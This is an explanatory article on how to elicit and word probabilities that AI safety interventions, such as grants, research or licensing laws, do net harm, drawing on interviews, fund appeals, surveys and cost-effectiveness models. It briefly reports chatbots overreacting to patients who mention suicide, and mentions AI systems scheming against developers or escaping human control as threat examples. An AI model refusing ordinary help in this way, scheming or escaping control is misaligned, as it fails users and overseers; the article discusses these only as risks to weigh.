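# Eliciting explicit probabilities that a safety intervention is net harmful

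## Why ask for the probability that safety work does harm

An AI safety intervention is an action that aims to lower the risks from advanced AI systems. Examples include funding a research project, publishing a paper on how to catch a model lying, restricting the training of very large models by law, and deciding which requests a company's chatbot will refuse. The people who take these actions mostly expect them to help, but someone can also ask them how likely an action is to leave things worse. An elicitation is a set procedure for getting a person, called the respondent, to state such a belief as a number.

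A safety policy can have bad side effects without doing net harm. In the comments on *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, a developer of health-care software complained that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic react so badly to any patient who mentions suicide that the application has to stay on older ones. That is a real harm, but the policy is net harmful only if harms like this one outweigh whatever it prevents elsewhere. The developer couldn't make that comparison, and usually nobody can, so the answer has to be a probability.

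### How safety work can backfire

The most familiar worry is that safety research speeds up AI capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop the method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by one of the method's early developers, credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that RLHF made little difference to ChatGPT, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

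Safety work can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. He gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 and released that October. Suppose a team finds a way to detect whether an AI system is scheming against its developers. The method may work but lead people to think the problem is more solved than it is and move on to other things. Or it may draw researchers away from another approach that would have worked, and then fail.

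Political polarisation is a third way safety work can do harm. Karnofsky thinks AI is more exposed to it than global health, because nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI some coalition wants the exact opposite of whatever a group is trying to do. For example, a campaign to win one senator's vote for a bill that limits the size of language models could lose the vote and also lead the senator's party to see AI safety as the other side's cause, which would make the next bill harder to pass. Karnofsky's evidence is anecdotal. He has heard many stories of people who did good safety work and badly annoyed someone important.

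Finally, an intervention can concentrate power. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, described the dilemma. People who fear that AI systems will escape human control want few projects, tight rules and close supervision of computing power, while people who fear that a small group will use AI to seize control want the technology spread as widely as possible. A licensing law that left three companies free to train the largest models would reduce the first danger and add to the second. Karnofsky infers that most work touching policy has close to a 50% chance of doing harm, because it pushes towards either centralisation or dispersal. That inference seems too quick, because it holds for someone who has no idea which danger is greater but much less for someone with a considered view.

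Of these examples, only RLHF has happened, and people who know its history well still disagree about whether it helped or hurt. The others describe mechanisms that show harm is possible but not how likely it is.

### The concepts behind the number

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that a grant will do net harm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will.

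The sign of an intervention is whether its total effect is good or bad compared with the counterfactual, which is what would happen if nobody carried it out. Much of the disagreement over RLHF is about the counterfactual. If OpenAI could have built nearly the same product by imitation learning, then RLHF added little to the race that followed, however large the race was.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the probability of harm, *H* for the average size of the harm if there is harm, and *B* for the average size of the benefit if there is benefit. If the intervention is certain to make some difference, then

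expected value = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

If the probability of harm *p* is 0.2 and the benefit and the harm *H* are both 100 units, the expected value is 80 − 20 = 60. If *H* rises to 500, the expected value falls to 80 − 100 = −20, even though *p* is unchanged. An intervention that is good in expectation can still turn out badly, so asking whether it is harmful in expectation is different from asking whether it will actually do harm.

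Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a funder gives each of fifty grants a 20% probability of harm and about ten of them do harm, the funder is well calibrated at that level. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a single forecast as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

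The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A forecaster whose real credence is *q* and who announces *f* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *q*. For example, a person who believes 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16 for saying 0.2 and about 0.18 for saying 0.05. The forecast can only be scored if somebody eventually learns the outcome, and people rarely learn the net effect of a safety grant.

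### Two decision-makers who gave numbers

A little over four hours into the interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people doing concrete safety projects could be reasonably confident of a net benefit, with perhaps a 60% chance that a project was positive and a 40% chance that it was neutral or harmful, or whether the split was closer to 51/49. Karnofsky thought there was somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, though not a great deal. Wiblin said he would put work on security, alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at about 60/40 when judged 20, 30 or 50 years later, though he thought any given piece of work would most likely make no difference. Over a billion years, 51/49 sounded more realistic to him.

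Karnofsky said he would probably accept 60/40 odds of doing more good than harm for work with limited impact. For impact on the scale that draws most people into the field, he tended to think the odds were "worse than 51/49" and would shrink towards "50+ε%" as people noticed more considerations they had missed. He also expects people to overestimate how reliably good their own actions are.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote describes this as a paraphrase and quotes him at length, so careful readers can recover the original. The paraphrase turns a bound, "worse than 51/49", into a point estimate. It also counts all of Wiblin's second category as harm, though that category included neutral results. Karnofsky was talking about people's projects in general, judged by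 their effect on the entire future, but the paraphrase applies the figure to his own actions and drops the time horizon. It isn't a wild distortion, because he added that he has to live with the possibility that his own ultimate impact is negative, and he used 51/49 himself near the end of the interview. But "49%" looks like an elicited probability, when Karnofsky was responding quickly to somebody else's figures.

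Karnofsky's number also carries less information about AI safety than it seems to. He said that handing out bed nets against malaria would also come very close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. His number therefore mostly reflects the time horizon, and a respondent who reasons like this will give nearly the same answer for every grant. Some philosophers go further and argue that over such horizons nobody has a justified view of whether even the expected effect is good or bad, a condition they call cluelessness. A probability so close to one half is also almost impossible to check. A forecaster who correctly says 0.49 beats one who always says 0.5 by an average Brier score of 0.0001, and it would take tens of thousands of judgments with known outcomes to tell the two apart.

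The other statement comes from a grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, mostly on AI risk in its later years, and its managers have decided to shut it down (*Closing the LTFF*). In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh asked the public for about $4.4 million for this fund and a sister fund in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). A reader replied that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety is really a front for funding AI capabilities, and suggested that other donors might like some reassurance that giving was not actively harmful.

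The fund manager who answered, almost certainly Linch (2023), wrote that he could not show donations to be definitely net positive, because the claim would be untrue. Speaking only for himself, he doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have more than a 70%, or perhaps 60%, chance of being net positive. He put the figure lower for people who do not expect a serious risk of extinction fairly soon. He thought the most obvious way for the fund to do harm was to advance capabilities more than safety.

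Another reader was surprised, having thought that most people in the movement were close to certain that their work helped. Linch explained that any specific plan, such as getting a particular senator to back a particular bill, depends on a long chain of assumptions, each of which can fail. He hoped that many such plans together would be more likely to do good than any one alone. A hundred independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, produce a net benefit about 97% of the time. If each grant's chance of doing good is only 51%, it takes around ten thousand grants to reach the same probability. Linch noted that real grants offer less assurance than this, because one very bad grant can cancel the gains from all the others and grants that rest on the same worldview tend to fail together. Karnofsky also agreed that doubling all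 safety work at once would probably have better odds than 51/49.

Linch himself warned readers against relying on his figures. He called them "very much not resilient", meaning that they would be expected to change a lot with more thought or evidence. Almost any figure from just above 50% to about 90% seemed defensible to him. He also admitted that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants and could not name its ten worst. His figures therefore rest on general argument rather than a count of past results.

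### From a list of risks to a probability and a size

Funders more often list possible harms than estimate their probability. The 2023 appeal listed these downside risks: the funds had limited control over grantees, who might spread hazardous information or damage reputations; pooled donations gave a single grantmaker control of more money; and small grants might keep talented people out of better jobs. It gave no probability or size for any of them. It also did not mention the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, which stopped the $300,000 donor and which Linch thought was the most obvious danger.

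Lists like this are easy to lengthen. In the same discussion, another participant listed more than half a dozen ways one promising alignment grant could backfire. For example, the research might make models just safe enough for companies to press on faster, or prevent a small disaster that would have frightened governments into acting. The participant could have gone on "all day", but still favoured funding such research. Nearly every grant has such a list, so a funder cannot use the lists to decide which grant to turn down. The lists can still help respondents estimate the probability of harm, since someone who has not thought through how harm could occur has little to base a number on.

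An elicitation collects two estimates: the probability *p* that the intervention leaves things worse than a stated alternative, and the size of that harm, *H*, relative to the benefit if things go well, *B*. If the intervention is certain to make some difference, its expected value is positive as long as *H*/*B* is below the break-even point, (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Probability of harm | Expected value turns negative once the harm exceeds the benefit by a factor of |
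|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 49% | 1.04 |

If the intervention might also make no difference, the limit on the ratio of harm to benefit is the probability of benefit divided by the probability of harm. Wiblin's merging of "neutral" with "harmful" matters here because "60/40" can then describe projects with very different limits. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of hurting, the limit is 1.5. If it has a 60% chance of helping, a 35% chance of doing nothing and a 5% chance of hurting, the limit is 12.

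With figures like these, a funder can choose the safer of two equally promising grants. If one reviewer says 10% and another says 45%, the funder can ask the second how the harm would happen. If that reviewer thinks the paper would help competitors build stronger models, the funder might pay for the research on condition that the team withholds some details. In other cases the number may change nothing. Karnofsky puts his odds barely above even, but still calls AI safety a great cause and is excited to work in it. Jesse Clifton, however, stepped down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk because of similar doubts, according to *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*.

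## Wording the question so that the answer has one meaning

When a funder asks "How likely is this grant to be net harmful?", the respondent has to choose what to compare the grant with, when to judge it, what counts as harm, and how to treat the possibility that the grant has little effect. Two people with identical beliefs can make these choices differently and answer 1% and 50%, leading the funder to think they disagree about the grant.

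### The alternative

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wanted to invite researchers to apply for grants to measure what language models can do in practice. Better measurements might help people spot dangerous models, but they might also show companies where to invest. She asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the invitation would be positive or negative, "ignoring opportunity cost" (the value of the best other use of the same time and money). Of the 30 who replied, 25 chose "Positive" or "Lean positive", one chose "Lean negative", nobody chose "Negative", and four had no idea.

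The words about opportunity cost made a difference. One respondent who chose "Positive" added that there was about a 50% chance Cotra had something better to do with her time. If Cotra had asked how likely the invitation was to be worse than her best alternative, the same beliefs would have led this respondent to answer about 50%.

When a funder has several good applications, a grant can be much more likely to turn out worse than an alternative grant than to turn out worse than nothing. If two grants look equally promising, each has a 50% chance of turning out worse than the other, even if each has only a 10% chance of being worse than nothing. It seems odd to call the lesser of two good grants "net harmful", so it's better to ask about opportunity cost separately.

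"Compared with nothing" also needs care, because someone else may do the same work anyway. Suppose a respondent thinks that publishing a method for detecting deception in models has a 20% chance of doing harm, compared with a world where nobody publishes it. The respondent also thinks there is an 80% chance that another laboratory would publish much the same method within months. Publishing then makes little difference four times out of five, so the probability that it does harm is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

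The respondent also needs to know exactly what the action is. Another person in Cotra's survey thought the invitation was probably good if it paid for small fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) under about $1 million, but thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that trained a frontier model on a wide range of games. Someone with this view has to guess which applications will arrive before giving a probability for the invitation as a whole.

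### The date

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put the odds for some kinds of safety work at 60/40 over a few decades and 51/49 over a billion years. Both figures can come from the same opinion of the work.

Suppose the total effect of a grant follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of +1 unit of benefit. The standard deviation measures how widely the possible effects spread around that mean, and about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. The probability of realised harm is the share of the curve that lies below zero:

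probability of harm = Φ(−mean / standard deviation),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*.

| Mean effect | Standard deviation | Probability of realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 16% |
| +1 | 10 | 46% |
| +1 | 100 | 49.6% |

When the standard deviation is much larger than the mean, the probability of harm is close to 0.5 − 0.4 × (mean / standard deviation). Making the standard deviation ten times larger, with the same mean, therefore brings the probability ten times closer to one half. If Wiblin's 40% and 49% both refer to harm, an increase of about that size would move the probability from 40% to 49%.

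The spread grows with time because a grant keeps having unforeseeable consequences. It changes who takes which job, which company leads and which bill passes, and those changes have further effects. If each year adds an independent random effect of the same typical size, averaging zero, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. A standard deviation of 1 after one year becomes 10 after a hundred years and 100 after ten thousand. The expected effect stays at +1. Real effects won't follow this rule exactly, but *Causes and uncertainty*, a series of reports from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, includes an empirical estimate of how uncertainty increases over time.

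Answers to a question about all long-run effects therefore approach 50%, which hides differences between grants. If a second grant has a mean effect of +2 and a standard deviation of 1, its probability of harm is 2%, compared with 16% for the first grant. If both standard deviations are 100, the probabilities are 49.2% and 49.6%, which no respondent can reliably tell apart. Some respondents will think that no number is justified over such a long horizon, and they need a different way to answer.

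The drift occurs only if the unforeseeable effects grow faster than the expected one. Rethink Priorities avoided it in the cross-cause model that it released in 2023 to compare charitable projects of very different kinds. It assumed that work on extinction risk raises or lowers the risk for a few decades and has no permanent effect on it. A longer horizon increases the number of future people whose lives depend on the outcome. Looking beyond the default limit of 1,000 years therefore makes both the possible gain and the possible loss larger, but doesn't change the probability that the project raises the risk.

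Long horizons still made that model's results unstable. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the estimated expected value switched between positive and negative across sets of 150,000 simulations and stabilized only after billions. The project decides whether humanity survives in very few simulations, but those few carry enormous gains or losses, so the average depends on which of them come up. A respondent who imagines three or four far-future scenarios probably gets an even less reliable estimate.

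A fixed date stops the drift, but it can be read in two ways. "By 2036" might cover only effects that have happened by then, or it might cover all effects as people in 2036 would judge them. Suppose a grant helps a company build a system in 2035 that escapes human control in 2038. The grant has done great harm, but only on the second reading. One solution is to ask how much danger the world is in at the end of 2036, which includes the risk of later harm.

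A question can also ask about several periods separately. In the cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities published in 2026, users give a weight to each of six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years. The model multiplies a fund's effect in each period by that period's weight, then adds the results to get the fund's score. Any weight clearly above zero on the last period can produce very large scores for funds that work on existential risk. A respondent who has to interpret "in the long run" also chooses how to weight the periods, but their answer doesn't show which weights they chose.

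### The measure of value

Cotra told her respondents that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought this was harmful, other things being equal, but that the benefits outweighed the harm. If asked, she would have given a high probability that the work would speed up AI and a much lower probability that it would do more harm than good overall.

The licensing law from the previous section raises the same problem. A respondent might think the law has a 10% chance of increasing the risk that AI systems escape human control, and a 60% chance of increasing the risk that a small group seizes power. The respondent could give either figure as the "probability of harm". To combine them, the respondent has to decide how bad one danger is compared with the other, and people who agree on both figures can still disagree about that.

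Formal models also involve such choices. For extinction risk, Rethink Priorities counted years of human life in its 2023 model. It included disasters that kill many people without ending the species, but not survivable outcomes as bad as extinction. On that measure, a policy that prevented extinction by setting up a permanent dictatorship would look like a pure gain. The measure is still usable if everyone knows what it leaves out.

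A funder who wants to compare respondents should probably fix one measure, such as the probability of a defined catastrophe. That measure leaves out smaller harms, such as chatbots reacting badly to any mention of suicide, so a funder who cares about those has to ask about them separately. If respondents instead judge by their own values, their answers may differ because their ethics differ rather than because they disagree about what the grant will do.

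### A bad outcome or a bad bet

Realised harm means that the intervention turns out worse than the alternative, and harm in expectation means that its expected value is negative. Either can occur without the other. The intervention in the previous section with a 20% chance of doing 500 units of harm had a negative expected value, but it would probably turn out well. A grant whose value has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 100 is almost as likely as not to turn out badly, even though its expected value is positive.

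A respondent can sensibly give a probability for realised harm, because they don't know what will happen. Their own beliefs determine whether the intervention is harmful in expectation, so someone who has worked those beliefs out can answer that question yes or no. An answer like 30% to that question only makes sense as a forecast of what the respondent would conclude with more evidence or more thought.

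Take a respondent for whom the grant's effect has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 10. After a month of research, this person expects to have a revised estimate of the mean, which will probably be close to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three answers to "How likely is it that this grant is net harmful?" are then correct:

- 46%, if the funder means that the grant turns out to do harm.
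- 2%, if the funder means that the respondent would think it a bad bet after the research.
- 0%, if the funder means that it is a bad bet on the respondent's present beliefs.

The 2% reflects how well the respondent's view would hold up to new evidence, which a funder may want to know when deciding whether to pay for more research before making the grant. It is not an estimate of how often such grants do damage.

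Cotra's survey about a request for proposals (RFP) she wanted to send out could be read in more than one of these ways. In her account of the survey, she wrote that she believed the benefits outweighed the costs in expectation. But her guidance to respondents gave the example of a person whose "probability that this RFP is negative" is 55%. That could mean the chance that the RFP turns out badly or the chance that it is a bad idea on the best available reasoning.

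Under the guidance, respondents also had to compare their confidence with their usual confidence on disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone who rarely goes above 55% on such questions should answer "Negative" at 55%, while someone who often reaches 90% would presumably choose "Lean negative" at the same probability. One person who chose "Positive" wrote that they were not confident the invitation was net positive, but were about as confident as they ever get in this field. So nobody can convert the 25 favourable answers into an average probability. Cotra mainly wanted to know whether most of her colleagues would stop her, and the scale was good enough for that.

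Caution can also distort an answer. A respondent who believes the probability of harm is 20% may report 40% because they give extra weight to avoiding harm. If the funder then applies its own caution to the 40%, it counts caution twice. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model scores each fund under eight attitudes to risk, rather than reducing negative effects to a single probability of harm. The attitudes range from plain expected value, through discounting optimistic scenarios, to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harm. Changing the attitude changes the score but not the estimates of what might happen. Such changes can be large. One user of the 2023 model found that nearly all the risk-averse weightings gave a large AI safety project a negative value on the default settings.

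### Room for no effect

Most grants probably make no noticeable difference to whether a catastrophe happens. If respondents can only choose "good" or "harmful", they must either leave out the large probability that a grant makes no noticeable difference or split it between the two answers.

In each simulation, Rethink Priorities' 2023 model randomly determined whether certain critical events went well. If they did, the simulation recorded the project's full value, and otherwise it recorded no value or a negative one. According to default settings copied out by a user, a very large AI safety project had a 97.3% chance of having no effect, and any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. In its own overview, Rethink Priorities wrote only that AI projects have a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk by default. A critic discussing that overview complained that a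 project costing more than $8 billion had only a 3% chance of success. The critic seems to have rounded up the 2.7% chance of having any effect, in which case the chance of success is about 1.9% (70% of 2.7%).

With these settings the project has a 1.9% chance of doing good (0.027 × 0.7) and a 0.8% chance of doing harm (0.027 × 0.3). The answer then depends on the question:

| Question | Answer |
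|---|---|
| If the project has an effect, how likely is the effect to be bad? | 30% |
| How likely is the project to do harm? | 0.8% |
| How likely is the project to do no good? | 98.1% |

Wiblin's category of "neutral or harmful" corresponds to the last row.

The 0.8% figure is the most likely to mislead a funder. A funder who put it into the break-even rule for interventions that are certain to make a difference, (1 − *p*)/*p*, would conclude that the harm could be about 122 times as large as the benefit before the project became a bad bet. The true limit is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. Giving the funder all three probabilities prevents this mistake.

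The 0.8% is the probability that the project raises the risk of a catastrophe, not the probability that it causes one. If backfiring would raise that risk by one percentage point, the project has a 0.008% chance, or about one in 12,000, of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. In most simulations the outcome is the same with or without the project, which is probably why one user who modelled an AI project costing more than $10 billion saw no effect in over 99.6% of simulations. Respondents therefore need to know whether "harm" means a higher risk or an actual catastrophe.

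These defaults are not evidence about real projects. Rethink Priorities staff told readers to put "very little trust" in them because the team could not agree on better ones. A reader pointed out that the defaults made the large AI project more likely to fail than the small one. The reader expected the large project to have a lower chance of no effect and higher chances of both success and backfire, and a team member agreed. If the chance of no effect fell from 97.3% to 80% and the chance of harm given some effect stayed at 30%, the overall chance of harm would rise from 0.8% to 6%.

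The question also needs to define how small an effect must be to count as "no effect". Another user objected that real effects are continuous, so an effect of exactly zero should almost never occur. The developers replied that small side effects, such as the salaries a charity pays, would add noise without meaningfully changing the results. That is reasonable for a model, but respondents who have to choose their own threshold will choose different ones. In the example with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 10, the probability of harm is 46% if every effect counts. It falls to 27% if effects smaller than 5 units in either direction count as immaterial.

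The threshold for a material effect shouldn't be so high that it excludes every ordinary grant. In the 2023 model, the default range for a small AI project was a reduction in existential risk of 1 to 55 in a million. A threshold of 0.01%, or 100 in a million, would count every effect in that range as immaterial. A threshold of one in a million is hard to picture, but it would include the effects such a project is meant to have.

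### Opposition to funding

Many stated opinions on AI policy answer a question about funding rather than harm. For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Max Räuker and Michael Aird contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 whom they believed to know the field, and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Respondents could therefore oppose a goal by saying they felt negatively about funding it.

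A respondent who opposes funding a goal may think it would make things worse, that it would achieve nothing, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. In an online discussion about making governments "smarter about AI policy", one participant noted that some objections were less claims of net harm than doubts that the goal would matter much. Support is also ambiguous, because a respondent may want to fund a goal they think has a 40% chance of backfiring if the possible benefit is large enough.

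Some negative answers come purely from arithmetic. At an event on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees about marginal resources, and some took this to mean how they would reallocate a fixed total. These attendees had to give something a negative weight to keep the total unchanged, even if they thought every option was good.

When well-informed people oppose an intervention, that is still a good reason to ask them whether they expect it to do harm. But the follow-up question has to name a specific action, because people can pursue the same goal in good and bad ways. A respondent might favour licensing in general but expect a particular bill to backfire. The date of the answer also matters. Rethink Priorities ran the survey before the release of ChatGPT, and one author later warned that readers might notice odd omissions because events since then had opened up new policy opportunities.

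### A model question

The wording below is for an imaginary grant. It measures harm by the level of risk on a fixed date, so that it includes dangers that have not yet caused damage, and it separates realised harm, harm in expectation and opportunity cost. A funder would then ask how large the harm and the benefit would be.

> The fund is considering a grant of $300,000 over two years to a university team. The team will build tests of how well language models carry out long software projects, run the tests on publicly available models, and publish both the tests and the results.
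>
> Please compare two cases. In one, the fund makes the grant on these terms. In the other, the fund refuses and leaves the $300,000 unspent until after 31 December 2036. In both cases, assume that other funders, researchers, companies and governments react as you would expect them to.
>
> Judge the two cases by the level of risk on 31 December 2036. "Risk" means the probability, as a fully informed expert would estimate it on that date, that before 2100 AI systems or people using them kill more than a billion people or permanently take power from everyone else. If this has already happened by 31 December 2036, the risk is 100%. Ignore any other effects of the grant, good or bad.
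>
> 1. How likely is each of these results? Your three answers should add up to 100%.
>
>    - The grant lowers the risk by at least one in a million: ___%
>    - The grant changes the risk by less than one in a million in either direction: ___%
>    - The grant raises the risk by at least one in a million: ___%
>
>    Please report what you believe will happen, and do not raise or lower a figure to be on the safe side.
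>
> 2. Now take the average of all the effects on the risk that you think possible, and weight each one by its probability. On average, does the grant lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged? If you cannot tell, please write that instead.
>
> 3. Suppose that the fund would otherwise give the $300,000 to the best of its other applicants. How likely is it that this other grant would leave the risk lower than the university team's grant would? ___%

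## Asking how large the harm would be

A funder who always chooses the grant with the lower probability of harm will sometimes choose the worse grant. Take two actions that each do one unit of good if they go well. Action A has a 30% chance of doing harm, but the harm would be no larger than the benefit. Action B has only a 5% chance of doing harm, but the harm would be twenty times as large. The expected-value formula from the first section, extended to actions that might make no difference, compares them:

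expected effect = P(benefit) × average benefit − P(harm) × average harm.

| | P(benefit) | Average benefit | P(harm) | Average harm | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 70% | 1 | 30% | 1 | +0.4 |
| Action B | 95% | 1 | 5% | 20 | −0.05 |

B does damage on average, even though A is six times as likely to do harm.

The average harm in this formula is the average over only those cases in which the action does harm. It can differ from the average benefit because an action may backfire in just the situations where the most is at stake. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and an action does either good or harm, by 1 unit in the first future and 100 units in the second. If the probability of harm is 30% in both, the expected effect is +20.2. If it is zero in the first and 60% in the second, the overall probability is still 30%, but the expected effect is −9.5. Rethink Priorities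 warned in its 2023 model that work on existential risk might have a massively negative expected value if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space.

Grantmakers often combine probability and size into one score. In 2023, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a lead reviewer scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed 2.9. The managers mostly tried to judge whether a grant would reach the threshold rather than track its expected cost-effectiveness. A scale like this cannot represent action B. If nine reviewers give +4 and a tenth, who foresees a disaster, gives −5, the average is 3.1 and the grant passes.

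The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, describes the same scale in *Our grantmaking process*, but it also tries to screen out grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". That screen could catch action B. But the fund puts no number on "high" or "large", so two reviewers could apply the screen quite differently.

### Averages, quantiles and ratios

Suppose the harm from action B is very uneven. In nineteen out of twenty cases where B does harm, the harm is 1 unit, because a confusing paper wastes other researchers' time. In the twentieth, it is 381 units, because the paper gives a careless company the missing piece of a dangerous system. The average harm is still 20, but the disaster has an overall probability of one in 400, so most ways of asking about the size of the harm will miss it.

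The simplest approach is to ask for the conditional average: "If this grant does harm, how large will the harm be on average?" The respondent has to imagine the ways the grant could do harm and weight each by its probability. Many people will probably picture one ordinary failure and answer 1. The funder would then calculate an expected effect of +0.90.

Another approach is to ask for quantiles of the whole distribution. The effect has a 10% chance of falling below its 10th percentile, and so on. The funder draws a curve through the answers and reads off the probability of harm where it crosses zero. If a respondent's 10th percentile is −2 and their 25th is +1, a straight line between them crosses zero at 20%. This takes more work, because the respondent has to put harms and benefits on one scale and think about all of them together. Even exactly right answers don't show the disaster in action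 B, whose 1st percentile is −1 and whose 10th, 50th and 90th are all +1. Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could still account for a large percentage of a project's expected value.

Respondents can also estimate how many times as valuable the grant is as a reference project. They need to know both projects well, but they don't need an absolute estimate of either. However, the answer is a single number, so a value of −0.05 times the reference could describe either a gamble like action B or a low-stakes grant that wastes a little time. A respondent who compares how the two projects usually go will rate action B and a safe reference project as equally good. The reference also has to be clearly beneficial, because if it were harmful, a grant "twice as valuable" would do twice the harm.

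Asking the same person in two ways shows whether their answers are consistent. If someone gives action B a 5% chance of harm and an average harm of 20 units, but also rates it as highly as a safe project worth 1 unit, at least one of those answers is wrong.

### Nine grants, each valued twice

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Nuño Sempere (2022) compared two methods on real grants. Earlier that year, he had surveyed six researchers on the relative value of different projects, in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. This time he asked six people whose judgement he trusted to estimate how valuable nine grants had turned out to be relative to each other. The grants were old enough to have some results. The six gave their answers as 90% intervals, such as "1 to 10".

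For the first method, participants compared the grants in pairs, and an app turned the comparisons into a single scale. For the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, then compared the reference grants with one year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant found this second task painful. After seeing both sets of results, participants gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. The exercise took 20 to 40 hours of people's time in total, or about two and a half to five hours per grant.

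Five people completed both methods, which produced 45 pairs of intervals. In 19 pairs, the same person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. One participant contradicted themselves on six of the nine grants and another on only one. The other 26 pairs are weak evidence of consistency, because wide intervals overlap easily.

The participants agreed more after the discussion. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, the widest of their six ranges was 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest was 48 to 90. Another range, −16 to 54, extended below zero. Sempere called the final estimates fairly concordant. The six ranges for this grant all overlap, but only between 48 and 54. He treated the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy because social pressure could also have produced it.

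Participants could enter negative values, but Sempere combined the paired comparisons with a geometric mean, which doesn't work reliably with negative numbers. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 4 and 9 it is 6. For 4 and −9 it isn't a real number, and for −4 and −9 the formula gives +6, which turns two harms into a benefit. Sempere wrote that negative values "wrought havoc" with the combined results. One participant later described the comparisons involving possibly negative items as "really poor".

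The format also determined the probability of harm, which nobody asked participants to estimate. A range such as "48 to 90" stood for a lognormal distribution, which never falls below zero, so it implies no chance of harm. If the range from −16 to 54 is a 90% interval of a normal distribution, it implies a 19% chance of harm. But it's hard to know what these figures mean, because Sempere did not make clear whether participants should give a range for a grant's actual value or for its expected value.

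A commenter on the experiment raised the same difficulty. Suppose someone thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being relevant. They could multiply all their estimates by 0.2 or give a wide distribution with most of its weight near zero. The commenter would have preferred a single expected value for each grant. Someone replied that distributions can reveal disagreements that single figures hide. The first commenter also noticed that the combined range for one grant went down to −73, although no individual's range went below −2.4. Another commenter objected that the briefing for participants included the organiser's own opinions of the grants, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

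A funder who wants to know about harm could ask separately for the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the size of the benefit. Respondents would then only have to give positive sizes, which would avoid the trouble with negative numbers.

### Units

A reference project is useful as a unit only if everyone pictures the same thing. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. Across the 50 usable responses, the median value of a researcher was $125,000. Respondents valued a 5-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 32.5 people making good explanatory videos. One reader found this absurdly low for a government that can bind every leading laboratory. Another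 thought the video makers might well be worth more, because he took the improvement to mean 5% of the government's present competence, which he considered very little. A third said that even among researchers who fit the description "exceptional", the best may have more than 10,000 times the impact of the worst. A specific completed grant would therefore make a better unit than a type of person.

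A change in the probability of catastrophe has a more definite meaning, but people find it hard to estimate. One of Sempere's participants estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post, describes a calculator for people considering a career in the field. In that post, the work of about 1,100 researchers lowers the risk by either 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on one assumption that nobody has measured. The period also matters. According to *What does good look like for longtermism?*, lowering the risk of extinction over the whole future by 0.01 percentage points achieves much more than lowering the risk in one century by that amount, because a species that survives this century can still die out in the next.

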